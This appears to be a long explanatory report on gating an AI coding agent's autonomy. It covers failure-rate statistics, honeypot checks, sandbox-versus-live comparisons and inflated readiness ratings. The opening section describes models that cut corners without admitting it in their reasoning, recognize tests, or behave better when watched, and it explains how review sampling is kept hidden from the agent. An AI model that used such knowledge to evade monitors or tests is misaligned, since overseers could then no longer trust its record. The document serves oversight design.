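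A model that is cutting corners may mention it in its written reasoning. But a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, as Højmark and colleagues point out, and its written reasoning often does not match what it finally does. Training could make this evidence less reliable. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might only learn to stop mentioning them. An assessor who read only the reasoning would see the same improvement either way.

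An admission in the agent's reasoning is useful evidence against letting it pass a gate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it should pass. The company should ask its supplier whether training penalized anything the model wrote in its reasoning. It should also check the log to see what the agent did. If the agent reports previewing a page on a phone-sized screen, the log should contain that preview.

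### Countermeasures

Held-out cases are test cases that the agent's developers haven't seen and the model wasn't trained on. They prevent the model from giving memorized answers and the team from tuning the agent to the test. The company has a steady supply, because last month's requests arrived after the supplier finished training the model. Someone outside the agent's team should keep the cases, and the company should retire them once the team has seen the results.

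New cases may not be as hard as the old ones, which makes scores difficult to compare. Epoch's researchers had this trouble when they tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a video game that models might know from years of online discussion, and on its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel, but Mantell and Stewart note that the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The company can reduce the problem by having engineers do some of the new cases too. Held-out cases also don't stop an agent from recognizing that it is in a test.

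Unannounced checks deal with that more directly. Someone adds a prepared request to the ordinary queue, such as a banner change that would promise customers a discount nobody has approved. It comes from a real employee's account and looks like the other requests. If the agent tries to release the change, a separate control stops it before it reaches the website. The company could start these checks at level 1 or 2, when an engineer would catch the change anyway, and continue them after the agent is promoted.

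Such checks have to stay rare, or they will waste engineers' time and become easy to spot. The agent might also recognize a test from a detail that the tester overlooked. If it declines the request, the company cannot be sure it would have declined a real one. A failure is more informative, because the agent broke a rule whether or not it suspected a test.

The company can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests and in live use. It could count how often the agent checks a page before finishing, asks for help, or tries to open files outside its folder. Suppose the agent checks 98% of pages in the sandbox and 80% on live work. Whatever the cause, the sandbox result overstates how often it checks live work. The agent may be responding to the test, or live requests may be more rushed and confusing. To separate these explanations, the team can replay a sample of the live requests in the sandbox.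 If the agent then checks 98% of those pages too, the requests are unlikely to be the cause, and the team should look for other differences between the two settings.

If an engineer reviews everything in both settings, a match between them is less reassuring than it looks. To vary what the agent believes about review, the company could tell it on randomly chosen tasks that nobody will read the change before release, though an engineer still would. Højmark and colleagues warn that models may distrust claims in their instructions, so they changed models' beliefs through training instead. The company has good reason to refuse promotion if the agent behaves worse on those tasks, but if its behavior doesn't change, it may not have believed the message.

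Customers usually cannot retrain a supplier's model in that way, so the company should ask the supplier for its own results on grader-pleasing. The company can also avoid giving the agent clear signs of which changes will be reviewed at level 3. The system should choose the 10% sample at random after each release and keep the choice out of anything the agent can read. The agent could then detect at most that an engineer might review any change, which is still less scrutiny than it had when it earned its record at level 1.

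## How much evidence a gate should require

Even with realistic tests, the coding company has to decide how many results are enough. In one week of shadow running, the agent would have released 200 changes, and engineers rejected six. Some of those six may have had only minor errors, such as a badly cropped image. For level 3, the company mainly needs to know about critical failures, which are errors harmful enough that the gate sets a separate limit on their frequency. An example would be a banner promising a discount that nobody approved.

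If none of the six was critical, the agent has made 200 changes without a critical failure. This is limited evidence that critical failures are rare, because an agent that fails critically on average once in every 100 changes would still have about a 13% chance of making 200 changes without a critical failure.

### The zero-failure rule

If an agent fails on a proportion p of its changes, and the failures are independent, its chance of completing n changes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants this chance to be no more than 5% for any agent that is too unreliable to promote. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

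n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. An agent that completes n changes without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below p. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below p. It means that an agent with a rate of p or higher would pass at most 5% of the time. A quick approximation is n ≈ 3/p, known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests and gets the numbers of trials in this table.

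| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 500 changes a week | Critical failures the limit would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Under a week | 5 a week |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 weeks | 26 a year |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 60 weeks | 2 or 3 a year |

A limit of 1% would allow 260 critical failures a year, though it may sound strict. The company should decide how many failures it could tolerate in a year and calculate the limit from that number.

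The times in the table assume that all 500 weekly changes count as trials. For level 3, only the 200 that the agent would have released count, so the three tests would take a week and a half, 15 weeks and almost three years. The company could go faster by replaying old requests, but someone has to check the results, and 2,995 checks at 12 minutes each take about 600 hours. Live drafts need no extra checking, because engineers already review them all at level 1.

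Waiting longer may not help, because the agent will change. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the agent completes only about 2,600 relevant changes before the evidence goes out of date. Even a perfect record would show only that the agent fails less often than about once in 870 changes. In the earlier example, dropping review saved time only if serious mistakes occurred less often than once in 2,000 changes. Showing that would take 5,990 trials, so the company would need replay as well as live drafts.

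### When the agent fails once

One critical failure in 299 trials raises the upper bound that the company can state with 95% confidence from 1% to about 1.6%, but it does not prove that the agent's failure rate is above 1%. To show a rate below 1%, the company needs 473 trials if the agent fails one of them and 628 if it fails two. *CORE-RL* (2026) points out, in its calculations for testing other AI systems, that the required number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

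Before the test starts, the company has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans for 299 trials with no failures, then extends the test to 473 when one occurs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

A longer test that allows a failure is fairer to good agents. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing each of the three tests compared in the table.

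| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Requiring a perfect record would therefore hold back about a quarter of agents whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. Allowing one failure reduces that to 8% and, at 200 changes a week, adds less than a week to the test.

### Trials that are worth less than they look

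The zero-failure rule requires independent trials, but the coding agent's requests often arrive in groups. Twenty banner changes for one campaign may all use the same template and instructions, so if the agent misunderstands the campaign, it may get many of them wrong. For the same reason, the company learns little more from 20 good banners than from the first few.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to survey statistics in the 1960s. For groups of m trials with a correlation of ρ between trials in the same group,

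design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With trials in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 2.9. Multiplying the required number of trials by 2.9 raises it from 299 to 868 for a 1% limit, and from 2,995 to 8,686 for a 0.1% limit.

Kaur warns that using the design effect this way is only an approximation, and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies from group to group. Under one such model, the beta-binomial, the company in this example would need 28 groups without a failure, or 560 changes, so 868 is cautious. The company cannot estimate the correlation from critical failures if there are none, but it could use smaller mistakes, such as drafts that engineers rejected for minor reasons.

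Running the same request repeatedly adds even less. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, repeated trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48. At that correlation, ten runs of one task give about as much evidence as two independent tasks, and a hundred runs give hardly more. The company should therefore spend most of its testing time on different requests.

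Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch only 80% of critical failures, a 1% limit on the rate of failures they find implies a 1.25% limit on the true rate (1% ÷ 0.8). To show a true rate below 1%, the agent would need 373 trials without a detected failure. The company can estimate the reviewers' detection rate by planting faulty changes, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, and the limit would then be about 1.7%.

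Asking an AI model to check each change ten times gives much less evidence than ten independent checks, because a model that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings from the same model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

These corrections multiply. With reviewers who catch 80% of failures and a design effect of 2.9, the company needs about 1,080 trials to show a failure rate below 1%. At 200 a week, that takes more than five weeks instead of a week and a half.

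### Trying again until the agent passes

If an agent that is too unreliable to promote has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The decision authority might see only the passing report, which would look the same as a first-time pass.

Restarting the count after every failure has the same effect. Suppose the company promotes the agent as soon as it completes 299 changes in a row without a failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually reach that streak by luck, on average after about 1,900 changes. AWS's rolling window of 50 actions is open to the same problem.

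A gate can pass an agent that isn't ready simply because the team checks the results too often. If the team checks an ordinary statistical test every day and stops when the result is favourable, the agent gets a new chance to pass with each check. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of a gate that promotes new versions of robot-control software, repeated checking raised the false-promotion rate to 16%, about three times the intended rate. In a simulation of game-playing agents with no real difference to find, *AV-AIVAT* (2026) reports that stopping at the first favourable result produced a false finding 61% of the time.

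There are tests that allow constant checking. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes them as a form of betting, and the coding company could use a simple version:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) after every change without a critical failure, and by 0.1 after every critical failure.
3. Pass the agent if the score reaches 20.

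If the agent's failure rate is 1% or more, its score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team looks. An agent with no failures passes after 332 changes, compared with 299 under the fixed rule, and an agent with one failure needs 587. Requiring more changes is reasonable because the team can stop at any time.

This test accounts for repeated checks of one agent but not for repeated versions of it. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small models that kept changing their own instructions and accepted any change that raised their score on the same 40 problems. Between 30% and 42% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. A betting test accepted only the real improvement, but its 5% error limit applied to each proposed change separately. If the coding team submits five versions of its agent, the company still needs a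 stricter standard for each. Allowing each version a 1% chance of passing wrongly keeps the total chance below 5%, but each version must then complete 459 trials without a failure.

A team that has fixed a fault can fairly ask for a new test, since the old results are for a different version. But *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence in the fix requires running the new version for a long time. The company should restart the count after a fix, and its report to the decision authority should list every earlier attempt.

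### Average success and consistency

A failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across requests. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of requests correctly. One always succeeds on nine of ten equally common kinds of request and always fails on the tenth. The other has a 90% chance of success on every request. If each agent must handle the same request correctly four times in a row, the first succeeds on 90% of requests and the second on about 66%.

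The first agent is much easier to promote safely, because the company can find the tenth kind of request and put it outside the operating limits, which it can't do with the second agent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times. For a task with success rate p̂, the consistency score is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the company needs the success rate as well.

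The researchers tested 15 models, released over the 24 months to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Reliability improved only slightly in that time, despite large gains in capability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled technical faults such as failed tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. These results are a reason to measure consistency. They don't reliably show how current agents would score, because the study used only two benchmarks and newer models have since come out.

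Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar gap in newer models, using questions that most people find easy. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, they averaged 86%. They had the ability, since they reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

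Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, and each question needed only a single reply, so that 86% doesn't estimate how agents perform at work. But the coding company could easily make the mistake they warn about if it judges the agent by drafts engineers have already sent back once.

The company can test consistency in the sandbox by running each request several times, then running reworded versions of it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) treats these as separate measures because an agent might respond the same way every time to one wording but differently to another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest counting a task as passed only if every run succeeds and leaves no unwanted side effects. But in the zero-failure calculation, 100 requests run four times each are much closer to 100 trials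 than to 400.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live use, with higher standards for agents that work without human approval. They also report safety separately from their overall reliability score.

### Harms too rare to test for

Some failures would be unacceptable even once in several years. For example, the coding agent might add a script to a sign-up page that sends customers' details to a stranger. Suppose the company would accept this at most once in a million changes, or about once in 38 years at 500 changes a week. To show such a low rate, the agent would have to make about three million changes without this failure, which would take 115 years.

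Aviation engineers met this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini considered a common requirement for aircraft systems, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. Engineers would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before they could give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

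Butler and Finelli (1991) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

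Other evidence, such as a company's record of past promotions, helps only modestly. Suppose a company has promoted ten agents successfully and started with no view about how often its methods work. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for n successes in a row, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives only a 92% chance that the next promotion will succeed. They argue that combining such a record with a long test raises confidence, but not dramatically.

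Adding a backup doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove that a system is safe, because proving that the backup fails independently would take just as much. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so independence can't be assumed. A second AI model that checks the coding agent's work has the same limitation, especially if both come from the same supplier.

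Deliberately attacking an agent is a much more efficient test than waiting for it to fail. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's method, one failed attack would divide the odds that the agent is unsafe by nine. The 90% is only a guess unless the attackers have tried their method on an agent with a known weakness. The whole attack counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because the attackers choose each message based on the last reply. A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety if the agent recognized the test.

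The results also depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing all four steps within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

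The coding company could apply this result by clearing the agent's workspace and temporary passwords after every task, so that the agent cannot build on earlier attempts to get around a restriction. The calculation holds only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in live use than in the test, which the test cannot show.

The best approach is to make safety depend less on a failure rate that nobody can measure. *Design for validation* recommends this for aircraft computers, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows how much testing it can save. Suppose the company can prove that the dangerous script could get through in only 1% of changes, perhaps because a filter blocks scripts everywhere except on a few special pages. It then needs about 30,000 trials on those pages instead of three million across the site. If it extends the filter to the special pages, it no longer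 needs to estimate how often the agent would try to add a script, but it does need to check the filter very carefully.

When the company cannot rule out a failure, it can limit the damage. If each change goes to 1% of visitors for the first hour, a fault caught in that hour reaches 99% fewer people. The rollback tool can then restore the old page. Neither measure is enough for irreversible harms, such as leaked customer details, so the company should remove the access that would let the agent cause them.

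The company can bring these measures together in a written safety argument, which Pan and colleagues call a reliability case. It sets out each claim, the evidence for it, and the changes that would make that evidence out of date. A short version for level 3 might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change prices, payment code or customer data | Inspection of the permission rules, and attempts to break them | Any change to permissions or folders |
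| The agent cannot release a script | Inspection of the filter, and tests with planted scripts | Any change to the filter or page templates |
| Engineers can remove a bad page quickly | Unannounced tests of monitoring and rollback | A change to either tool or to the rota |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes cause a critical failure | 2,995 trials without a failure, corrected for similar requests and missed faults | A new model, instructions or tools |

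Only the last claim depends on counting the agent's failures. The table shows the decision authority which claims rest on testing and which rest on restrictions, although a neat table can also make weak evidence look better than it is.

### Weighing a wrong promotion against a wrong refusal

The 95% standard is a convention, and it takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Kaur offers a way to include this. Let L be the cost of wrongly promoting an agent divided by the cost of wrongly holding it back. The company should promote the agent when

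odds that the agent is unsafe ≤ 1/L

If wrongly promoting an agent is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, a gate should promote an agent only if the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1 to 100.

The coding company can estimate L from its earlier figures of 12 minutes to review a change and 400 hours to fix a serious mistake. If one in 1,000 changes contains such a mistake, repairs take an average of 24 minutes per change, so dropping review loses a net 12 minutes per change. At one in 5,000, repairs average 4.8 minutes per change, so keeping review wastes a net 7.2 minutes. If both errors would last equally long, L is 12 ÷ 7.2, or about 1.7.

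If the company initially thinks these two failure rates are equally likely, about 640 changes without a serious mistake would justify promotion. That would take just over three weeks at 200 changes a week. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take 15 weeks, and because these mistakes are cheap, the extra wait would cost more than it saved.

But if harm to customers makes a wrong promotion 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the agent must make about 5,750 changes without a serious mistake, which takes 29 weeks. The model may well change before then, so for riskier work, narrowing the operating limits or keeping human approval is usually better than waiting for more trials.

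The formula also depends on the starting odds. It requires less evidence if the company already thinks the agent is probably safe, and a team that wants the agent promoted can easily persuade itself of that. The company should therefore write down the costs and the starting odds before anyone sees the results.

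## Who should assess readiness and how ratings become inflated

The number of critical failures recorded depends on who classifies them. Suppose the coding agent completes 299 changes, and one of them puts last month's price on a banner. Under the zero-failure rule, the agent misses the 1% limit if the assessor calls that a critical failure, but passes if the assessor calls it a minor slip. The engineer who built the agent and whoever answers customers' complaints could easily disagree about which it is.

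Weapons and space programmes have long had inflated technology readiness levels (TRLs), partly because the people who assign the ratings often want the project to go ahead. Several documented ratings were probably too high, but the cause is clear in few of these cases.

### Documented cases

The most recent case comes from the US Army, which wants to replace the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are developing rival interceptors, and the Army plans to choose one after an operational assessment in the summer of 2027. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Army's programme office assessed all the critical technologies itself and found some less mature than the contractors had reported. Officials could not say definitively why, but they suggested that the contractors may have read the definitions less strictly.

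That explanation is plausible, but it is the most charitable one. Only one contractor will go on to the next stage, so both have a reason to look ready. This motive does not prove that either of them exaggerated, and GAO does not say how many ratings differed or by how much.

The NPOESS weather satellites, a project of the Departments of Defense and Commerce, are a less obvious case of inflation. GAO found that only one of the 14 critical technologies was mature when the programme began, which was risky but didn't mean the ratings were inflated. Further verification testing by the contractor later showed that one technology was less mature than previously thought. GAO also concluded in 2002 that the Army had overestimated the maturity of critical technologies on the Crusader, the artillery system whose list of critical technologies was incomplete.

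In 2011, NASA's Earth Science Division noticed that it could not fairly compare the missions it was considering, because each mission's advocates had rated their own technology using informal procedures and inconsistent readings of the definitions. Leete, Romero and colleagues describe NASA's response in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*. In 2013, systems engineers from three NASA centres reviewed 14 instruments for three planned missions. Each instrument's team first rated its own work in a spreadsheet that divided the instrument into parts. The team could assign a level to a part only if it answered yes to every question for that level. The reviewers then met each team and recommended changes.

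The instruments were rated between TRL 4 and TRL 7, but the procedure was less rigorous than it sounds. Teams had trouble following the questions consistently, and reviewers tended to rely on their memory of the questions. Most justifications were informal descriptions with no reference to a test report. Some mistakes made an instrument look less ready than it was. For example, one team gave its lowest rating to simple, standard flight software because nobody had started writing it yet.

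The review confirms that advocates' ratings were inconsistent, but it does not show how inflated they were. Leete and colleagues withheld the results for individual missions because the projects were competing and the results were sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers moved the ratings or in which direction.

### What people who use the scale say

Olechowski and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such disagreements by interviewing 19 employees at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, and by studying company guidelines where they could get them. They sorted their findings into 15 challenges, two of which concern whether a rating is valid.

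One reason ratings become inflated is that they are subjective. The person who knows a complex technology best is often the one leading its development, so organizations sometimes let that person rate it. Olechowski and colleagues point out that this person may be optimistic, competing for resources, trying to avoid scrutiny, or thinking of the effort already put in. An engineering manager at John Deere said that when technology readiness levels (TRLs) help decide which technology to use, "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher" than everyone else.

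The other problem is that readiness ratings are imprecise. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which one person asks for a specific test while another thinks a simulation is enough. Alstom's divisions were using at least three versions of the scale, so two divisions could correctly give the same component different ratings.

These interviews are good evidence that the problems exist in several industries, but 19 people are too few to show how common they are. Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) later ran a larger survey, reported in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*. They invited about 5,370 members of a systems engineering society and also posted the survey online. They received 190 responses, of which 167 were usable and 113 were complete enough to use in ranking the challenges.

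Each respondent saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every challenge appeared five times, so its score from each respondent could range from −5 (always picked as least critical) to 5 (always picked as most critical).

| Challenge | Rank out of 15 | Times chosen as most critical | Times chosen as least critical | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating components | 1 | 237 | 30 | 1.83 |
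| Imprecision of the scale | 6 | 116 | 76 | 0.35 |
| Subjectivity | 9 | 123 | 106 | 0.15 |
| Displaying the ratings | 15 | 32 | 334 | −2.67 |

If everyone had picked at random, each challenge would have received about 113 choices of each kind. Subjectivity came close to that because some respondents considered it one of the worst problems and others thought it hardly mattered. Individual scores for subjectivity had a standard deviation of 2.31, compared with about 1.4 for random picks.

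Tomaschek and colleagues warn against interpreting the order of the middle items, so the list does not show that imprecision matters more than subjectivity. The top item is a firmer result. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels*, combine the interviews with the survey and conclude that users find the complexity of whole systems the most critical difficulty.

The survey measured people's concerns, not how often ratings are inflated. Someone who rates their own project too generously may not see subjectivity as a problem. About two-thirds of the usable responses also came from people in leadership positions, who may not know how their staff decide on a rating.

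### Telling the causes apart

Ratings can be too high because the definitions are loose, the assessors are optimistic, money depends on the rating, or nobody has run the test that would reveal the problem. These causes need different remedies. Bringing in an outside assessor does not fix a vague criterion, and someone who wants to win a contract can still exaggerate readiness when the criterion is clear.

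| Cause | What it would look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loose definitions | People with nothing at stake disagree, and some ratings are too low | Rewrite the criterion and have the same people rate again |
| Optimism | Ratings are too high even when nothing depends on them | Compare private predictions with later test results |
| Money | Ratings rise before an award, or cluster at exactly the required level | Compare ratings for internal use with ratings for the buyer |
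| Missing evidence | Nobody can produce a test record, and the rating falls after a test | Run the missing test |

By these standards, NASA's review suggests that wrong ratings came mainly from loose definitions and thin evidence. A team that rates its own routine software too low has misunderstood the scale, since it gains nothing from the mistake. On NPOESS, further testing exposed the problem, which suggests that the earlier rating lacked evidence, though optimism may explain why nobody had tested more thoroughly before.

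The Army could give both interceptor contractors its own reading of each definition and ask them to rate the same test records again. If their ratings then matched the Army's, the officials' explanation would probably be right. If the contractors still rated themselves higher, the Army could ask to see the ratings they use internally.

Optimism and financial motives are the hardest causes of inflated ratings to tell apart. GAO describes ordinary optimism in programme managers who trust lessons from earlier programmes and so do not look closely at some technologies. It also warns that contractors may be overly optimistic, especially before a contract award. Ordinary optimism would not explain that timing, so money is probably involved in those cases. But GAO has only anecdotal reports of managers influencing a rating because of budgets, schedules or other goals.

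The coding company can separate some of these causes itself. Suppose the agent's team marks 17 of 20 gate criteria as met, while two engineers from another team mark only 11. The two groups find that they read several criteria differently, so they agree on clearer wording and rate everything again. The team now marks 14 and the other engineers still mark 11, so loose wording explained three of the six disagreements. The team then withdraws two more of its ratings because it cannot find a test record for them.

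The remaining disagreement is about whether engineers responded fast enough in a rollback drill. Both sides have read the same record and the same criterion. The agent's team may be optimistic or may just want the agent promoted, but the company does not need to know which. It can repeat the drill and have someone outside the team time it.

### When developers and their models do the grading

AI developers usually test their own models, write the reports and decide whether to release the models. All four causes can affect their ratings, and a fifth is possible when the developer uses a model as the grader.

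In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so Claude was in effect rating its own share of the work.

In Epoch AI's study of real work, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference might give Claude too much credit. But judging quality is different from judging who led a project, so Hong's result cannot be used to correct the 26%. A steady bias alone would also not produce such a steep rise. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate the August work, however, the change of grader could explain some of the rise. The best check would be for researchers to rate a random sample from both months without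 seeing the model's ratings.

The effect of an inflated rating depends on the gate. At a capability gate, exaggerating how much research Claude leads would make Anthropic more cautious, because Claude would appear closer to the automated-research threshold. At an authority gate, a model that overrates an agent's work would help promote the agent too early.

The coding company may still want a model to grade drafts, because engineers cannot recheck thousands of them. It can correct the result if engineers have graded some of the same drafts. Let a be the share of good drafts that the model passes, b the share of bad drafts that it passes, and r the share of all drafts that it passes. The true share of good drafts is then

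g = (r − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the model passes 95% of all drafts. In the sample that engineers also graded, it passed 98% of the good drafts and 60% of the bad ones. The true share of good drafts is (0.95 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60), or about 92%. So about 8% of the drafts are bad, although the model rejected only 5%.

The correction can become wrong when the agent changes, because b may change too. A better agent may make mistakes that look more convincing. If the grader passes 80% of the new agent's bad drafts, the same 95% pass rate means almost 17% of drafts are bad. The company therefore needs a fresh sample from engineers whenever the agent or the grader changes, and the sample must include enough bad drafts to estimate b. Using a grader from another supplier should reduce any bias a model has toward its own work, but the two models may still miss the same faults.

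### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator has less reason to favour the developer, but it usually depends on the developer for evidence. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's private figures, could check the reasoning and arithmetic much more easily than how Anthropic had produced the numbers. Readers of METR's October assessment could check even less because of Anthropic's redactions.

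Payment is another possible source of pressure. METR relies on donations and, as of 2025, had not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some had given it free access to models and computing credits. This arrangement is better than a fee from the developer because METR does not lose income by writing an unwelcome report, though it could still lose access. An evaluator that sells its services to developers could lose both income and access, which is a reason to ask who hired it and whether it can publish without the client's consent.

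The coding company will rarely have anything like METR's access to its supplier. It can ask who ran each test that the supplier cites, on which version of the model, who paid, and what the supplier removed before publication. But it needs its own assessors to judge whether the agent is ready for level 3.

### Choosing the assessors

GAO recommends an independent team for major decisions and suggests drawing its members from laboratories, research centres, universities, other parts of the agency or retired staff. Members should sign statements of independence. Yet the programme manager often recruits the team and supplies the documents it relies on. A manager who wanted a good rating could choose sympathetic experts without breaking any rule.

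NASA's reviewers were not complete outsiders either. They came from the centres developing most of the instruments, and they worked with NASA's Earth Science Technology Office. The office had funded several of the instruments and normally expects its projects to rise by at least one level in two or three years, so it had some interest in seeing progress. This does not mean the reviewers were biased, but a company should notice when an assessor described as independent has funded the project.

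Independent assessors are also scarce. The Pentagon's independent office for testing whether new weapons work received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports GAO's finding that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes. A company that requires an outside team to assess every small increase in an agent's autonomy will probably end up with long queues or careless reviews.

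Leete and colleagues sensibly suggest reserving the more independent assessors for decisions with higher stakes. They consider a self-assessment and a small review panel adequate for an early concept, but want an independent assessment before the team on an expensive mission claims TRL 6. The coding company could do something similar.

| Decision | Who assesses |
|---|---|
| Routine checks while the agent stays at level 1 | The agent's own team |
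| Level 3 on a few quiet pages | The agent's team, with two engineers from another team checking its ratings |
| Level 3 for text on the whole website | Engineers from other teams, chosen by the head of engineering |
| Any access to payments or customer data | Engineers from other teams and an outside specialist |

If only the agent's own team understands it, GAO allows that team to do the assessment, provided an independent board reviews its methods and findings. GAO also thinks programme staff can be useful as observers who explain why a test went wrong, as long as they do not decide whether it counts.

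### Checking the evidence and reporting the result

Independent assessors are of little use if they accept whatever they read. GAO wants them to interview the people who ran the tests, and wants the evidence for each rating cited down to the chapter or page. If the evidence is too weak, the assessors can ask for more or decline to give a rating. After its 2013 review, NASA redesigned its spreadsheet along similar lines. Each part now gets separate scores for things like the test environment, the documentation and how closely the tested version matched the final design, and the lowest score sets the rating.

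A neat file can still leave out tests that went badly, so the coding company's assessors should choose their own sample from the agent's logs. Suppose the team has marked 200 changes as correct, and the assessors recheck 20 at random. If the team was wrong about 20 of the 200, the assessors have about an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it was wrong about only four, the chance falls to about 35%. Spot checks expose careless grading well but can easily miss a few critical failures, so assessors should also recheck every case that the team reclassified from critical to minor.

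Recording dissent helps when assessors and managers disagree. Managers who check the report for factual errors can also use that review to argue for a higher rating. GAO recommends logging each issue and how the team resolved it, which makes such pressure easier to spot. GAO also wants dissenting views backed by evidence. That rule discourages idle objections, but it could silence an engineer who distrusts the rollback tool and has not had time to test it. The company could let that engineer record the concern and name the test that would settle it. Assessors should also write down their ratings before they meet, because otherwise they may all defer to the most senior person.

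A good assessment may still never reach the person who needs it. In NASA's 2013 review, reviewers sent their recommendations to the instrument teams, and the results went to headquarters through the officials responsible for each mission. Leete and colleagues concluded in their eighth finding that reviewers should report directly to the official who asked for the review. Otherwise, a development team could ignore the reviewers' advice without the official ever knowing.

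For the coding company, this means the assessors send their report to the head of engineering and the agent's team at the same time. Corrections or objections follow in a separate document, so nobody can soften the original. The head of engineering may still not act on the report. GAO reports that, even with the Army's stricter ratings of its interceptor technologies, officials expected the last of them to mature by the summer of 2028, although production was due to start early that year.

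## Deciding at the gate under schedule pressure

Suppose the coding company holds its gate on a Friday because the engineers who review the agent's drafts move to another project on Monday. The plan called for 1,080 changes without a detected critical failure and an unannounced rollback drill. The agent has completed 600 changes without one, which by the same arithmetic supports a limit of about 1.8% instead of 1%. Nobody has run the drill. The assessors state both gaps plainly in their report, and the head of engineering has to decide what to do about them.

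### The choices

| Choice | What it would mean here | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent stays at level 1 and the team must make a new request | The evidence shows that the agent fails a criterion, and more time would not help |
| Delay | The decision waits for the other 480 changes and the drill | Someone can collect the missing evidence, and waiting costs less than a likely mistake |
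| Promote within narrower limits | Level 3 for image captions on a few quiet pages | The existing evidence already covers the narrower work and its safeguards |
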